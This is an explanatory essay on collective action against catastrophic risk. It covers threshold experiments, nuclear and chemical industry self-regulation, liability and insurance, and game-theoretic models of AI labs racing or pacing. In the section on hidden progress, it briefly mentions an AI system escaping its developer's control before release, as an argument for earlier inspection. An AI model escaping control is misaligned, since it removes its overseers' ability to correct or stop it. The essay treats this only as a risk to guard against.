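Players in the laboratory know the range of possible thresholds and how likely each one is, but Titton (2026) notes in *The Uncertainty Premium of Climate Tipping Points* that for many climate tipping points it is hard to assign any probabilities. Some of the earlier experiments reviewed in *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* found that groups do better when they know the probabilities, while others found no significant difference. AI is at least as hard a case, because nobody knows how capable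 a system would have to be to cause a catastrophe, or whether the danger begins at any single level of capability.

### From students to states and firms

Barrett and Dannenberg see a parallel between their results and the climate talks, in which governments agreed on a limit to warming and then pledged cuts too small to meet it. In a 2016 talk, Barrett described a further experiment with Dannenberg in which a review of the players' pledges led them to set higher targets and pledge more, but not to contribute more. This closely resembles the Paris Agreement, but the resemblance doesn't show that an uncertain threshold causes governments to fall short. Governments would also promise more than they deliver if coal companies blocked their policies at home, or if they thought of warming as a gradual harm with no threshold.

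The eradication of smallpox is a better real example of a known threshold. In *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation*, Barrett (2016) models it as a game in which a country loses by eliminating the disease at home while it survives elsewhere, but gains if every country eliminates it, because only then can they all stop vaccinating. The target of zero cases everywhere left countries little to dispute, and the last natural infection occurred in 1977. Rich countries also helped poorer ones pay for vaccination, much as the rich players did in Tavoni's successful groups.

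Even with a known threshold, cooperation can be fragile in large groups. In Barrett and Dannenberg's 2012 experiment, only 2 of the 200 players who knew the threshold gave far less than they had pledged, but each caused a group to fail. If 1 percent of players did this in groups of a hundred, about 63 percent of the groups would contain at least one such player. The others would have to give extra as insurance, which would tempt more players to give less.

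Because the stakes were small, the experiments may underestimate how well states would cooperate. The limit of 15.8 chips is the loss divided by the net cost of a chip. If failure cost each player €150 instead of €15, the limit would be about 158 chips, and the theory would predict that groups could succeed even if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. The loss from a catastrophe that killed everyone would be enormous compared with the price of most safety measures, so a large state could gain from contributing even if its contribution was very unlikely to be decisive. No laboratory can test stakes this large, but governments have neglected much cheaper precautions, which suggests that a large national interest doesn't guarantee action.

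The experiments may overstate how much firms would cooperate. In these games, every player who helps to cause the loss also suffers it, but when a firm causes a disaster, most of the harm may fall on other people. A firm in that position may refuse to pay for prevention even if it knows exactly where the threshold is.

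## When have firms in other industries paid for shared safety?

Some of the harm from a firm's accident falls on its competitors. After BP's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico for every company. Firms that can suffer from each other's accidents have a reason to pay for safety together. American nuclear operators and chemical companies both set up programmes to do so, and the nuclear one seems to have worked much better.

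### Reputation as a shared good

Customers and voters often can't tell careful firms from careless ones. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30 percent to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies, so a firm with a good record suffered along with the others. Lenox (2004) observes in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* that failing to self-regulate often harms the whole industry.

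An industry's reputation is thus a public good for its members, and it is close to a weakest-link good, since one firm's disaster can damage the reputation of even the most careful firms. Suppose an industry has ten equal firms, and an accident would cost the firm responsible $2 billion and each of the others $0.5 billion in lost sales and stricter rules. A measure that lowers one firm's chance of causing such an accident by 1 percentage point is worth $20 million to that firm and $65 million to the industry as a whole. If the measure costs $40 million, the firm won't buy it on its own, but the industry would gain by making every firm buy it.

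Even a perfectly united industry would ignore harm to the public that no firm has to pay for, as would AI labs that stopped free riding only on one another. Reputation is also an imperfect proxy for safety. King and Lenox point out that fishermen who overfish deplete their own catch, while a chemical company suffers from pollution mainly if people blame the industry, so its trade association can respond by trying to change public opinion instead of reducing pollution. Nash, in a chapter for the US National Academies, found that trade associations had imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusted.

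The incentive is stronger when the likely victims are customers. In the 1950s only 20 percent of Americans were willing to fly, and airliners had 14 or 15 major accidents a year, according to *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the US commission's 2011 report on the Deepwater Horizon spill. Boeing could not sell many more aircraft until flying became safer. By 1991 there were about ten to twenty times as many flights but only four or five major accidents a year.

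### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission recommended stricter regulation and told the industry to set and police its own standards. That December the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body to which every US nuclear operator has belonged since. The title of the standard history, *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994), describes their position, because another accident at any plant could have led the public to demand that every plant close.

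The operators also shared some of the financial risk. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damage from an accident exceeds the responsible operator's insurance, all the others must contribute. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that this made the operators one another's insurers and pushed them to create INPO. But each could owe at most $5 million per reactor at the time, so fear of losing the plants was probably the stronger motive.

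INPO inspects each site about every two years. *Changing Business as Usual* describes a typical team of about 20 people. A third are permanent staff, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that one inspection. They spend two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and another week or two writing their report. The inspectors know how to run a reactor, and those on loan take what they learn back to their own plants.

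INPO then grades the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (margin of safety substantially reduced) and gives the grade privately to the company's chief executive. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), a company that ignores the findings faces growing pressure. Other chief executives talk to its chief executive, then its board is approached, and finally it is suspended. INPO had never suspended a company by then, but a suspended company would have struggled to get insurance. The operators' collective insurer can read the inspection reports.

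Chief executives also made up most of INPO's board, so criticism came from people whose opinion a utility's managers cared about. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), Michael Morris, the chairman of a utility with a nuclear plant, called the chief executives' involvement the key to INPO's success.

The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), backed INPO's efforts. King and Lenox report that INPO twice showed the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

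Safety did improve at American nuclear plants. In the early 1980s a typical reactor produced 63 percent of the electricity it could have produced at full power and shut down automatically six times a year. INPO reported that by 2007 the median was above 91 percent and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates had both fallen to about a seventh of their earlier level.

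These are INPO's own figures, and they don't show how much of the improvement INPO caused, because the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979. Operators also had their own financial reason to improve. At $40 per megawatt-hour, the extra electricity from running a 1,000-megawatt reactor at 91 percent instead of 63 percent would sell for about $98 million a year, more than INPO's entire 2007 budget of $81.6 million. Much of what INPO taught its members therefore paid for itself, so the case is weaker evidence that firms will make a real sacrifice for shared safety.

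INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten deep into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The plant had been under INPO's system for two decades. INPO called the discovery a defining moment for the industry and sent every plant recommendations on safety culture.

Some critics thought INPO gave the regulator an excuse to do less. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had given in to pressure and essentially left the industry to regulate itself. This is one official's view, but INPO does keep its grades from the public, so outsiders have to trust the NRC to act when a plant is dangerous.

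### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched a safety programme called Responsible Care the following year. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted it in 1989 and required all its members to take part.

Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 recommended practices between them. The codes listed what firms should manage but set no targets for results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could choose how much and could start with office paper. Each year it graded its own progress and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had expelled nobody for poor performance.

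King and Lenox tested whether this worked, using public records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of the same size in the same line of business, so that a company did not look bad just for being in a dirty one.

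The firms that joined tended to be large, well known and focused on chemicals, as one would expect if they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. They also polluted more than comparable firms. King and Lenox suggest that membership made careless firms look careful and could help them in court after an accident.

Members did not improve faster than non-members. In the simplest comparison they improved more slowly, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms. This stricter method relies on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so it provides little evidence about long-standing members. In a separate test, they compared the years before and after the programme began. From 1990, the annual rate at which firms cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and about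 2 for members.

Responsible Care may have done some good that this comparison hides. Members were supposed to help their suppliers and customers handle chemicals safely, and the programme may have drawn public attention to the firms outside it. Either effect would have made non-members cleaner, and so made members look worse by comparison. The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. King and Lenox also measured routine emissions rather than accidents like the one at Bhopal, which had frightened the public.

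In 2002 an industry spokesman answered the criticism in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* by saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes. From 2005 members also had to have outsiders certify their systems. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared members and non-members at 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no significant change in the likelihood or severity of accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants over the same years.

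Serious accidents are rare, so the accident study could have missed a modest benefit. The emissions result is harder to dismiss. A certifier who checks that a firm has a system for reducing waste may approve a firm whose waste stays the same.

### What made the difference?

| | Nuclear operators' institute | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Every US operator, 27 in 2007 | About 180 firms, most of the industry's output but a small minority of its companies |
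| Who checked | Inspectors and staff from other utilities | Each firm checked itself |
| Who saw the results | Chief executive, insurer and sometimes the regulator | The trade association |
| Cost of expulsion | Great difficulty in getting insurance | Loss of membership benefits |
| Regulator's role | Could inspect a plant and shut it down | None in enforcing the codes |

Neither organisation had expelled a member for poor performance, so the difference between them was what a firm risked by losing its membership. A nuclear operator might have had to stop running its plant, while a chemical company could leave its association and keep operating. Antitrust law also limits how severely competitors can punish one another, which makes an outside enforcer more important.

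Somebody with the power to punish a nuclear operator could see how well it was doing, and this seems to have mattered more than publicity. Publicity can't explain why the nuclear programme did better, because INPO kept its grades secret, while anyone could look up a chemical plant's emissions in federal records. The certification studies also suggest that consequences matter, since outside checks made no measurable difference when they had few consequences.

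King and Lenox suggest two further reasons. The nuclear industry had few firms, which makes each one's conduct easier to notice, as Olson argued. Regulation also limited competition between utilities, so an operator that spent more on safety was less likely to lose customers to one that spent less. Chemical companies had neither advantage. With only two cases that differ in so many ways, nobody can say how much each difference contributed.

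Two American cases show what can happen when government relies on voluntary programmes. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess many of their own risks under a voluntary programme. It ended the programme during the 2008 financial crisis, and its chairman called it fundamentally flawed. American power companies persuaded the government to rely on a voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of it. *Changing Business as Usual* chose both cases as warnings, so they don't show how often self-regulation fails. But they are consistent with King's later conclusion, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes rely on pressure from outside groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline members.

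### Making firms carry more of the harm

Liability law can make a firm bear more of the harm it causes without any agreement among competitors, and compulsory insurance can help when the firm has too few assets to pay for that harm. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion has a 1 percent chance each year of causing an accident that does $50 billion of damage, and a measure costing $100 million a year would halve that chance. The firm can lose only $10 billion, so it refuses the measure, which would save it an expected $50 million a year, half of what it costs.

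Now suppose the law requires the firm to insure against the full $50 billion, and the insurer charges a premium equal to the expected damage. Adopting the measure lowers the premium from $500 million to $250 million, so the firm adopts it. But if the insurer can't tell whether the measure is in place, the premium stays the same either way. The firm would then refuse even a version costing $40 million, which it would have bought without insurance. Economists use the term "moral hazard" for this weakening of the incentive to take care.

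Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. Insurers can inspect their customers, charge risky ones more, refuse cover to firms that ignore safety standards and pay for safety research. They have also underpriced risks to win business and encouraged customers to comply superficially or hide information. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, concludes that insurance can help most with catastrophic accidents that harm people other than a firm's customers, because ordinary competition does least to prevent them.

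He finds several such gaps among frontier developers. A developer that pays for safety research shares the benefits with its rivals, and an AI accident as notorious as Three Mile Island could damage them all. He thinks a broad requirement to buy ordinary insurance would do little. He instead proposes a requirement that covers only catastrophic risks and encourages the few large developers to form a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. The rule would forbid a developer from using an insurer that it alone owns and that covers only its own risks, because that would in effect be self-insurance.

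A mutual insurer would give AI developers some of the nuclear operators' reasons to watch each other. If five developers shared a $50 billion loss equally, an accident at one would cost each of the others $10 billion. But each would bear only a fifth of the loss from its own accident, so the mutual would have to charge careless members more. That requires inspectors who can judge the risk of an AI system, and rivals willing to let them in. Nuclear operators lend each other staff easily because they have few trade secrets to protect, but AI developers would find this much harder.

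### Where liability and insurance run out

An insurer needs some idea of how likely a loss is and enough money to pay for it, and for the worst disasters it has neither. If the insured firm in the example did $5 trillion of damage, its own $10 billion and its $50 billion of cover would pay for little more than 1 percent of it. Insurance cannot compensate anyone for human extinction, since no people or courts would remain.

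Governments sometimes promise to pay the losses that private insurers can't, as many do for nuclear accidents. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) questions whether taxpayers should do this for AI, since the public may gain less from AI than from vaccines or clean power. A guarantee also removes a firm's reason to worry about the largest losses, unless the government charges for it according to risk.

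Liability is also harder to enforce across borders. Tran gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on a freely available American model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, a local court can probably hold the company responsible, but the law on the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. Countries also differ in how much compensation they award and in whether victims can realistically get to court. If nine tenths of the damage from an accident falls in countries where victims can't collect, even a perfectly informed insurer will charge the firm for only the remaining tenth. To correct this, states would have to agree on common liability rules, but each would be tempted to protect its own companies.

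### Do safety rules protect incumbents?

Firms that help write safety rules may use them to keep out competitors. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it benefits them. A fixed cost is the simplest way to exclude newcomers. An inspection programme that costs $20 million a year takes 0.04 percent of revenue from a company with $50 billion in sales, and 40 percent from one with $50 million.

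INPO has recently faced a version of this dispute. In April 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reported that several companies developing new reactors were reluctant to join. In July, TerraPower became the first company developing new reactors to do so, according to *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (Nuclear News, 2026). Bill Gates is among TerraPower's backers, so its membership is little evidence of whether a poorer company could afford to join.

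The others may be reluctant because INPO's standards, which were developed for large conventional reactors, could impose needless costs on small ones of a different design. Or they may want the benefit of the industry's safety record without paying to maintain it. A startup also has fewer assets to lose in an accident than an established utility, so its competitors have good reason to worry about its standards. One way to tell why a startup is reluctant is to see whether it would accept equally strict inspection by somebody else, as a company that objects only to the incumbents' control should.

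An established firm may sincerely support a rule that costs it money but costs its rivals more, much as DuPont preferred limits on CFCs that applied to its competitors. Its support is therefore weak evidence of whether the rule serves safety or protects the firm from competition. Better evidence is whether the rule changes what established firms do, whether its demands grow with the danger of an activity, and whether accidents become rarer. A rule that exempts existing plants and imposes the same paperwork on every new one looks like protection. INPO's dues rise with the number of sites and reactors a member operates, which makes them easier to defend than a flat fee.

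Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety programme, did little to keep competitors out, because non-members could go on selling chemicals, but its codes may have protected dirtier members from scrutiny. Stricter requirements would have made scrutiny harder to avoid, but would also have given members more opportunity to exclude smaller firms. A regulator can reduce the risk of exclusion by setting the required level of safety itself and letting newcomers prove that they have reached it in their own way.

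## What do models of AI competition predict about safety?

AI developers are not sheltered from competition as American nuclear operators were, so a company that delays a model to make it safer may fall behind its rivals. Economists and political scientists have built formal models of this race to find out when self-interested competitors would slow down anyway. Whether they would usually depends on how large the shared danger is compared with the profit from getting ahead, and on how each competitor expects the others to respond.

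### When caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early and well-known model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team decides once how much safety to give up for speed, and the winner's choice determines the chance of disaster. In the model, extra teams and greater hostility between them can each raise that chance and, surprisingly, so can better information about one another's capabilities. Because each team chooses only once, the model can't show whether a team that slows down would persuade its rivals to follow.

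Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then affiliated with OpenAI, listed five factors in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that make developers more likely to cooperate on safety: developers trust each other, they all gain a lot if everyone is careful, a careful developer loses little if others are careless, a careless developer gains little if others are careful, and everyone loses a lot if nobody is careful.

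These factors are the five quantities that determine what a player should do in an assurance game. Suppose two developers get 3 each if both are careful and 0 if neither is. If only one is careful, it loses 2 and the careless one gains 2. A developer should then be careful if it thinks the other is at least 67 percent likely to be. If it lost only 1 by being careful alone, 50 percent would be enough. But if a careless developer gained 4 when the other was careful, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and a developer would do better to be careless even if it were certain the other would be careful.

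Regulation can reduce what a careful firm stands to lose. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives the example of a European rule that made electronics manufacturers switch to lead-free solder. Firms that complied had little to fear from rivals that didn't, because those rivals couldn't sell their products in Europe.

Askell and colleagues assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but acknowledge that this may be wrong. Later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that competition can lead firms to deploy AI too early, to gain the lead, or too late, to free ride on what their rivals learn by going first.

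Safety research can make rivals more reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) models two states competing to deploy a dangerous technology, such as an AI weapon. Each can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1. Losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by a smaller amount, which Stafford and colleagues call enmity.

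In one example, enmity is 0.3 and the weaker version has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. If the chance for the most powerful version is above about 20 percent, the states can settle on never using that version. Below about 17 percent, they always use it. A safety advance that cuts the most powerful version's risk from 21 to 16 percent can therefore increase the total risk, though a much larger advance would still reduce it. Safety advances are more likely to help when enmity is high, because the states would then use the most powerful version anyway.

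In the model, a close race can also be safer than a lopsided one, but only when enmity is high. In that case, a state that is behind but still has a fair chance of winning may deploy a system it barely understands. If it caught up, it could get the same performance from a version it understood better. When enmity is moderate, a state that is behind prefers to wait, and the danger rises as it catches up.

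### Racing or pacing

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow AI development to a safe speed without government intervention. They wrote in September 2026, after several heads of AI companies had called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. In their model, unlike Armstrong's, firms can change speed at any time and the race has no finish line.

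Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold marks how much capability the world can handle, given the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions. The threshold rises at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1, so a firm at full speed will eventually pass it.

There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once either is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or rate at which disaster strikes, depends on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold, regardless of which firm that is.

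Before a disaster, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate

exp(αA − βB).

When a firm develops at full speed, its profit grows at rate α. A rival developing at full speed reduces that growth by β. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms' profits still grow when both develop at full speed.

The hazard may rise as the firms move further above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh therefore summarise it as an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual hazard. They find three cases for the equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither firm gains by changing its own.

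| Effective hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Both race, and permanent pacing from a tie on the threshold is impossible |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Racing and pacing are both possible |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing is possible, and racing whatever happens is not |

A firm at full speed advances faster than the threshold by 1 − g, so if both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard is lower than this, racing makes both firms better off. If the leader's rival will race no matter what, the leader gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α by slowing to the threshold's speed, while the rival's progress hurts it just as much as before. Slowing alone is worthwhile only if it avoids a hazard larger than (1 − g)α.

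The two cutoffs differ by (1 − g)β. Firms may race in the range between them even though both would prefer to pace. This range therefore exists only because each firm's progress reduces the other's profit, and it widens as that effect grows.

### Why both outcomes can last

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard of 0.9 lies between them. The firms discount future profits at a rate of 3, and payoffs are multiples of a firm's initial rate of profit.

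Suppose the firms start level on the threshold. If both pace, their profits grow at 0.5, and each firm's payoff is 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4. If both race, their profits grow at 1 but they face the hazard of 0.9, so each firm's payoff is 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.3448, and both would rather pace together than race.

Suppose one firm is on the threshold and its rival is 0.1 behind. The leader slows to the speed of the threshold, but the rival always races. The rival catches up after 0.2 units of time, during which the leader earns 0.1504. The leader then resumes racing from a tie, which is worth 0.3448 at that point and 0.1892 after discounting. Its total is 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would have got by racing from the start, so a leader who expects its rival to race should not slow down.

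If the rival would instead start pacing once it caught up, the later profits would be worth 0.4 at that point and 0.2195 after discounting. The leader's total would be 0.3699, so it should slow down. The leader gives up the same lead in both cases, which differ only in what it expects the rival to do after catching up.

Once the rival is level, it has good reason to pace, because if it raced ahead, the other firm would race after it and the rival would get 0.3448 instead of 0.4. Each firm's best choice therefore depends on what it expects from the other, as in an assurance game, and the theory doesn't determine which expectation the firms will hold.

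Some experiments on AI competition don't test a shared danger. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares language models with people in a game where unsafe development moves a company forward 1.5 steps a round instead of 1. Unsafe development also raises the risk of a setback, but only the leading company can suffer one, so players mainly risk their own success.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider a strategy in which both firms pace until one departs from the plan, and then both race forever. In the middle range, this threat can sustain pacing, much as the threat of losing cooperation sustains a treaty. But here too, a firm that cheated might expect its rival to forgive it.

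To illustrate the cutoffs with hypothetical numbers, suppose a firm's own progress at full speed would double its profit every year (α = 0.7), but a rival at full speed takes away most of this growth (β = 0.6). Profits then grow by about 10 percent a year when both race. If the threshold rises at half of full speed, the cutoffs are 0.05 and 0.35. With a constant hazard above the threshold, these correspond to about a 5 percent and a 30 percent chance of disaster each year.

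In this industry, two firms could keep racing at a hazard of 0.3, which means a 26 percent chance of disaster every year. At a discount rate of 15 percent, pacing would be worth three and a half times as much to each firm as racing, but neither would gain by slowing alone. Rapid growth makes the upper cutoff this high, so firms may be slowest to restrain themselves when progress is most profitable.

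### When firms can hide their progress

AI companies usually have more capable models in their laboratories than on the market. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider firms that see each other's progress only after a fixed delay, when a model is released. During the delay, a firm can secretly speed up. By the time its rival notices and starts to race, it has a lead the rival can't close.

Their formula gives the longest delay under which pacing can continue. The table shows the results for the fast-growing industry above, again with a 15 percent discount rate.

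| Hazard above the threshold | Chance of disaster in a year | Longest delay that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 4% | Pacing is impossible at any delay |
| 0.06 | 6% | About 4 months |
| 0.10 | 10% | About 18 months |
| 0.20 | 18% | About 4.5 years |
| 0.40 | 33% | Any delay |

Secrecy does the most damage when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile. When the danger is larger, a firm that cheats has more to fear from the race that follows, so firms can tolerate longer delays in detecting cheating. Companies that disagree about the size of the risk will therefore disagree about how much inspection they need.

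Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator work inside the company. This would shorten the delay and make secret racing less attractive. It would not guarantee pacing, because in this version of the model both firms racing is also an equilibrium at every delay.

In the model, only released systems are dangerous. But a system that escapes its developer's control before release could cause harm before rivals or inspectors have had a chance to prevent it. Earlier inspection would give inspectors that chance, a second benefit that these calculations leave out.

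However, more transparency is not always better. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that cannot restart once they stop. Advancing the technology creates the danger, which ends when both firms stop. If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, they stop no later than the point where further progress would raise a firm's profit by a smaller percentage per year than the annual hazard. A firm that stops at that point knows its rival will see this and stop too.

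If firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped racing, a firm that stops may wait too long for its rival to follow. When the delay is long enough, both firms may race forever, which makes disaster certain. Even when detection is fast enough to prevent this, each firm would prefer the other to stop first.

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect its rival might be a type that never stops racing. With little trust, the firms always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race for ever. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race for ever.

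When trust is moderate, faster detection can make a firm less likely to stop first. The firm loses less by waiting for its rival to stop, so if it would otherwise have stopped immediately, it may now wait for proof that the rival has done so. If detection becomes faster still, stopping first becomes safe again. This result applies best to decisions that are hard to reverse, such as closing a research programme. A developer that only delays a training run can restart it if its rivals don't follow.

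### Would the results survive outside the model?

More than two firms are developing frontier AI, which may make pacing harder. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, when the industry's resources are divided among more firms, less goes to safety and more to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

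Many firms can still show restraint if they can all see what the others do. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of firms with perfect information, because each firm that stops knows that the next will see it and have reason to stop as well. But this requires every firm to trust that all the others will reason the same way. As in an assurance game with ten players, small doubts about each firm can add up to a large doubt that all of them will stop.

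*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* also makes the strong assumption that the safety threshold rises at a fixed speed whatever the firms do. In practice, AI companies pay for much of the research that would raise it. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. In the fast-growing industry, increasing g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the upper cutoff from 0.35 to 0.14, so racing stops being an equilibrium at a much lower level of danger. But a firm that pays for safety research also helps its rival, which brings back a free-rider problem that the fixed-speed assumption leaves out.

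Safety research that makes it less dangerous to exceed the threshold can increase the overall risk. At a hazard of 0.06, the two firms could sustain pacing and face no risk. If a new safeguard cut the hazard to 0.04, they could no longer sustain pacing, and if they raced instead, the chance of disaster within ten years would be about 33 percent. Stafford and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in their model of states. The reversal doesn't happen if the safeguard is good enough to make racing almost harmless.

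The firms in the model also agree on where the threshold is. Real developers disagree about how dangerous their systems are, and players in laboratory experiments usually failed to avert a catastrophe when they didn't know its threshold. Uncertainty alone doesn't rule out restraint in these models. In *Racing to Ruin*, disaster strikes as if the technology had crossed an unknown threshold, but the firms agree on how likely each further step is to cross it. Disagreement makes restraint harder, because a firm that honestly believes the threshold is higher will go further than its rival thinks safe, and the rival may take this for cheating and start to race.

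Finally, a disaster in the model costs the firms only their future profits. At a hazard of 0.04 in the fast-growing industry, racing is worth about 11 percent more to each firm than pacing, so two firms that could make a binding agreement would still choose to race, even if a disaster would kill millions of other people. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that firms would pace more readily if they took such losses into account. Their results therefore apply only to the question of when firms can protect their own shared interests.

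### How much of the race is free riding?

Free riding is only one reason firms race. Each firm ignores the danger its speed creates for others, but it also wants to take the prize from its rivals. Gan tries to separate these two reasons in a model where three labs each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable.

Gan models the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human experts in every scientific field. If the labs race, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they follow a common limit, set at the level best for them as a group, it lasts 69 months and the chance is 4.1 percent. The extra time helps because safety knowledge keeps accumulating while capability grows more slowly.

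If labs stopped competing for the prize but still ignored the danger to one another, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent by more than 90 percent of the difference between 75 and 4.1 percent. Competition accounts for less of the difference if each lab is first made to count the whole danger. Averaged over the two orders of making these changes, competition accounts for 65 percent of the difference, or 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

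These figures rest on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than on measurements of real labs. Gan also sets the strength of competition so that racing labs devote half of their computing power to capability research, as the scenario assumes. Competition therefore accounts for whatever speed the other motives in the model can't explain. If labs race partly because they underestimate the danger, the model will overstate the effect of competition.

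In Gan's model, making every lab devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety, instead of 5 percent, lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 53.6 percent, because the labs know more about safety but have just as much reason to hurry. Gan expects that the safety accord six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 won't slow the race, because it provides for audits but doesn't limit speed.

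*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the even bleaker conclusion that, in races where the winner takes nearly everything, a larger potential disaster does not deter firms from deploying first. Suppose the winner gets 10 and the loser nothing, and the new system has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, whoever deploys it. If each firm would lose 100 in the disaster, a firm can expect 10 − 10 = 0 if it deploys first and −10 if its rival does. If each would lose 1,000, the figures are −90 and −100. Deploying first is better by 10 in both cases.

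This argument assumes that the rival will deploy whatever the firm does. If the rival would wait as long as the firm did, waiting would avoid the disaster and be worth 0, so a firm facing a loss of 1,000 should wait. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to each other this way, which is why a larger hazard can make them stop racing.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that with enough firms in the market, companies may race even when they expect that winning would leave them worse off. Suppose five equal firms compete for a prize of 10, and there is a 15 percent chance of a disaster that costs each firm 100. The winner's expected payoff is 10 − 15 = −5. Each firm has a one-in-five chance of winning, so it expects 2 − 15 = −13 if it races. If it drops out and the risk stays the same, it expects −15. Each firm therefore does better by racing, although it would prefer that nobody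 raced.

A company that would lose by slowing down alone can benefit from a rule that slows everyone. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the researchers work, this could explain why some AI leaders call for regulation while investing billions in the technology. That explanation is plausible, but it is also plausible that these leaders want regulation to burden smaller competitors.

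### What could slow the race?

One firm's restraint can help if its rivals believe that it will last. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a company that credibly commits to spending more on safety gives its competitors a reason to slow down as well. Gan finds that if one of three labs adopts the pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than under a common rule. The size of the response depends on how the labs divide the prize, so neither result shows how much real competitors would slow down.

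Reducing the number of firms could also help, according to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, but limiting their resources has mixed effects. More resources always bring AGI sooner. When there are only a few firms, more resources can also make AGI safer, because each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster. A limit on computing power could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous.

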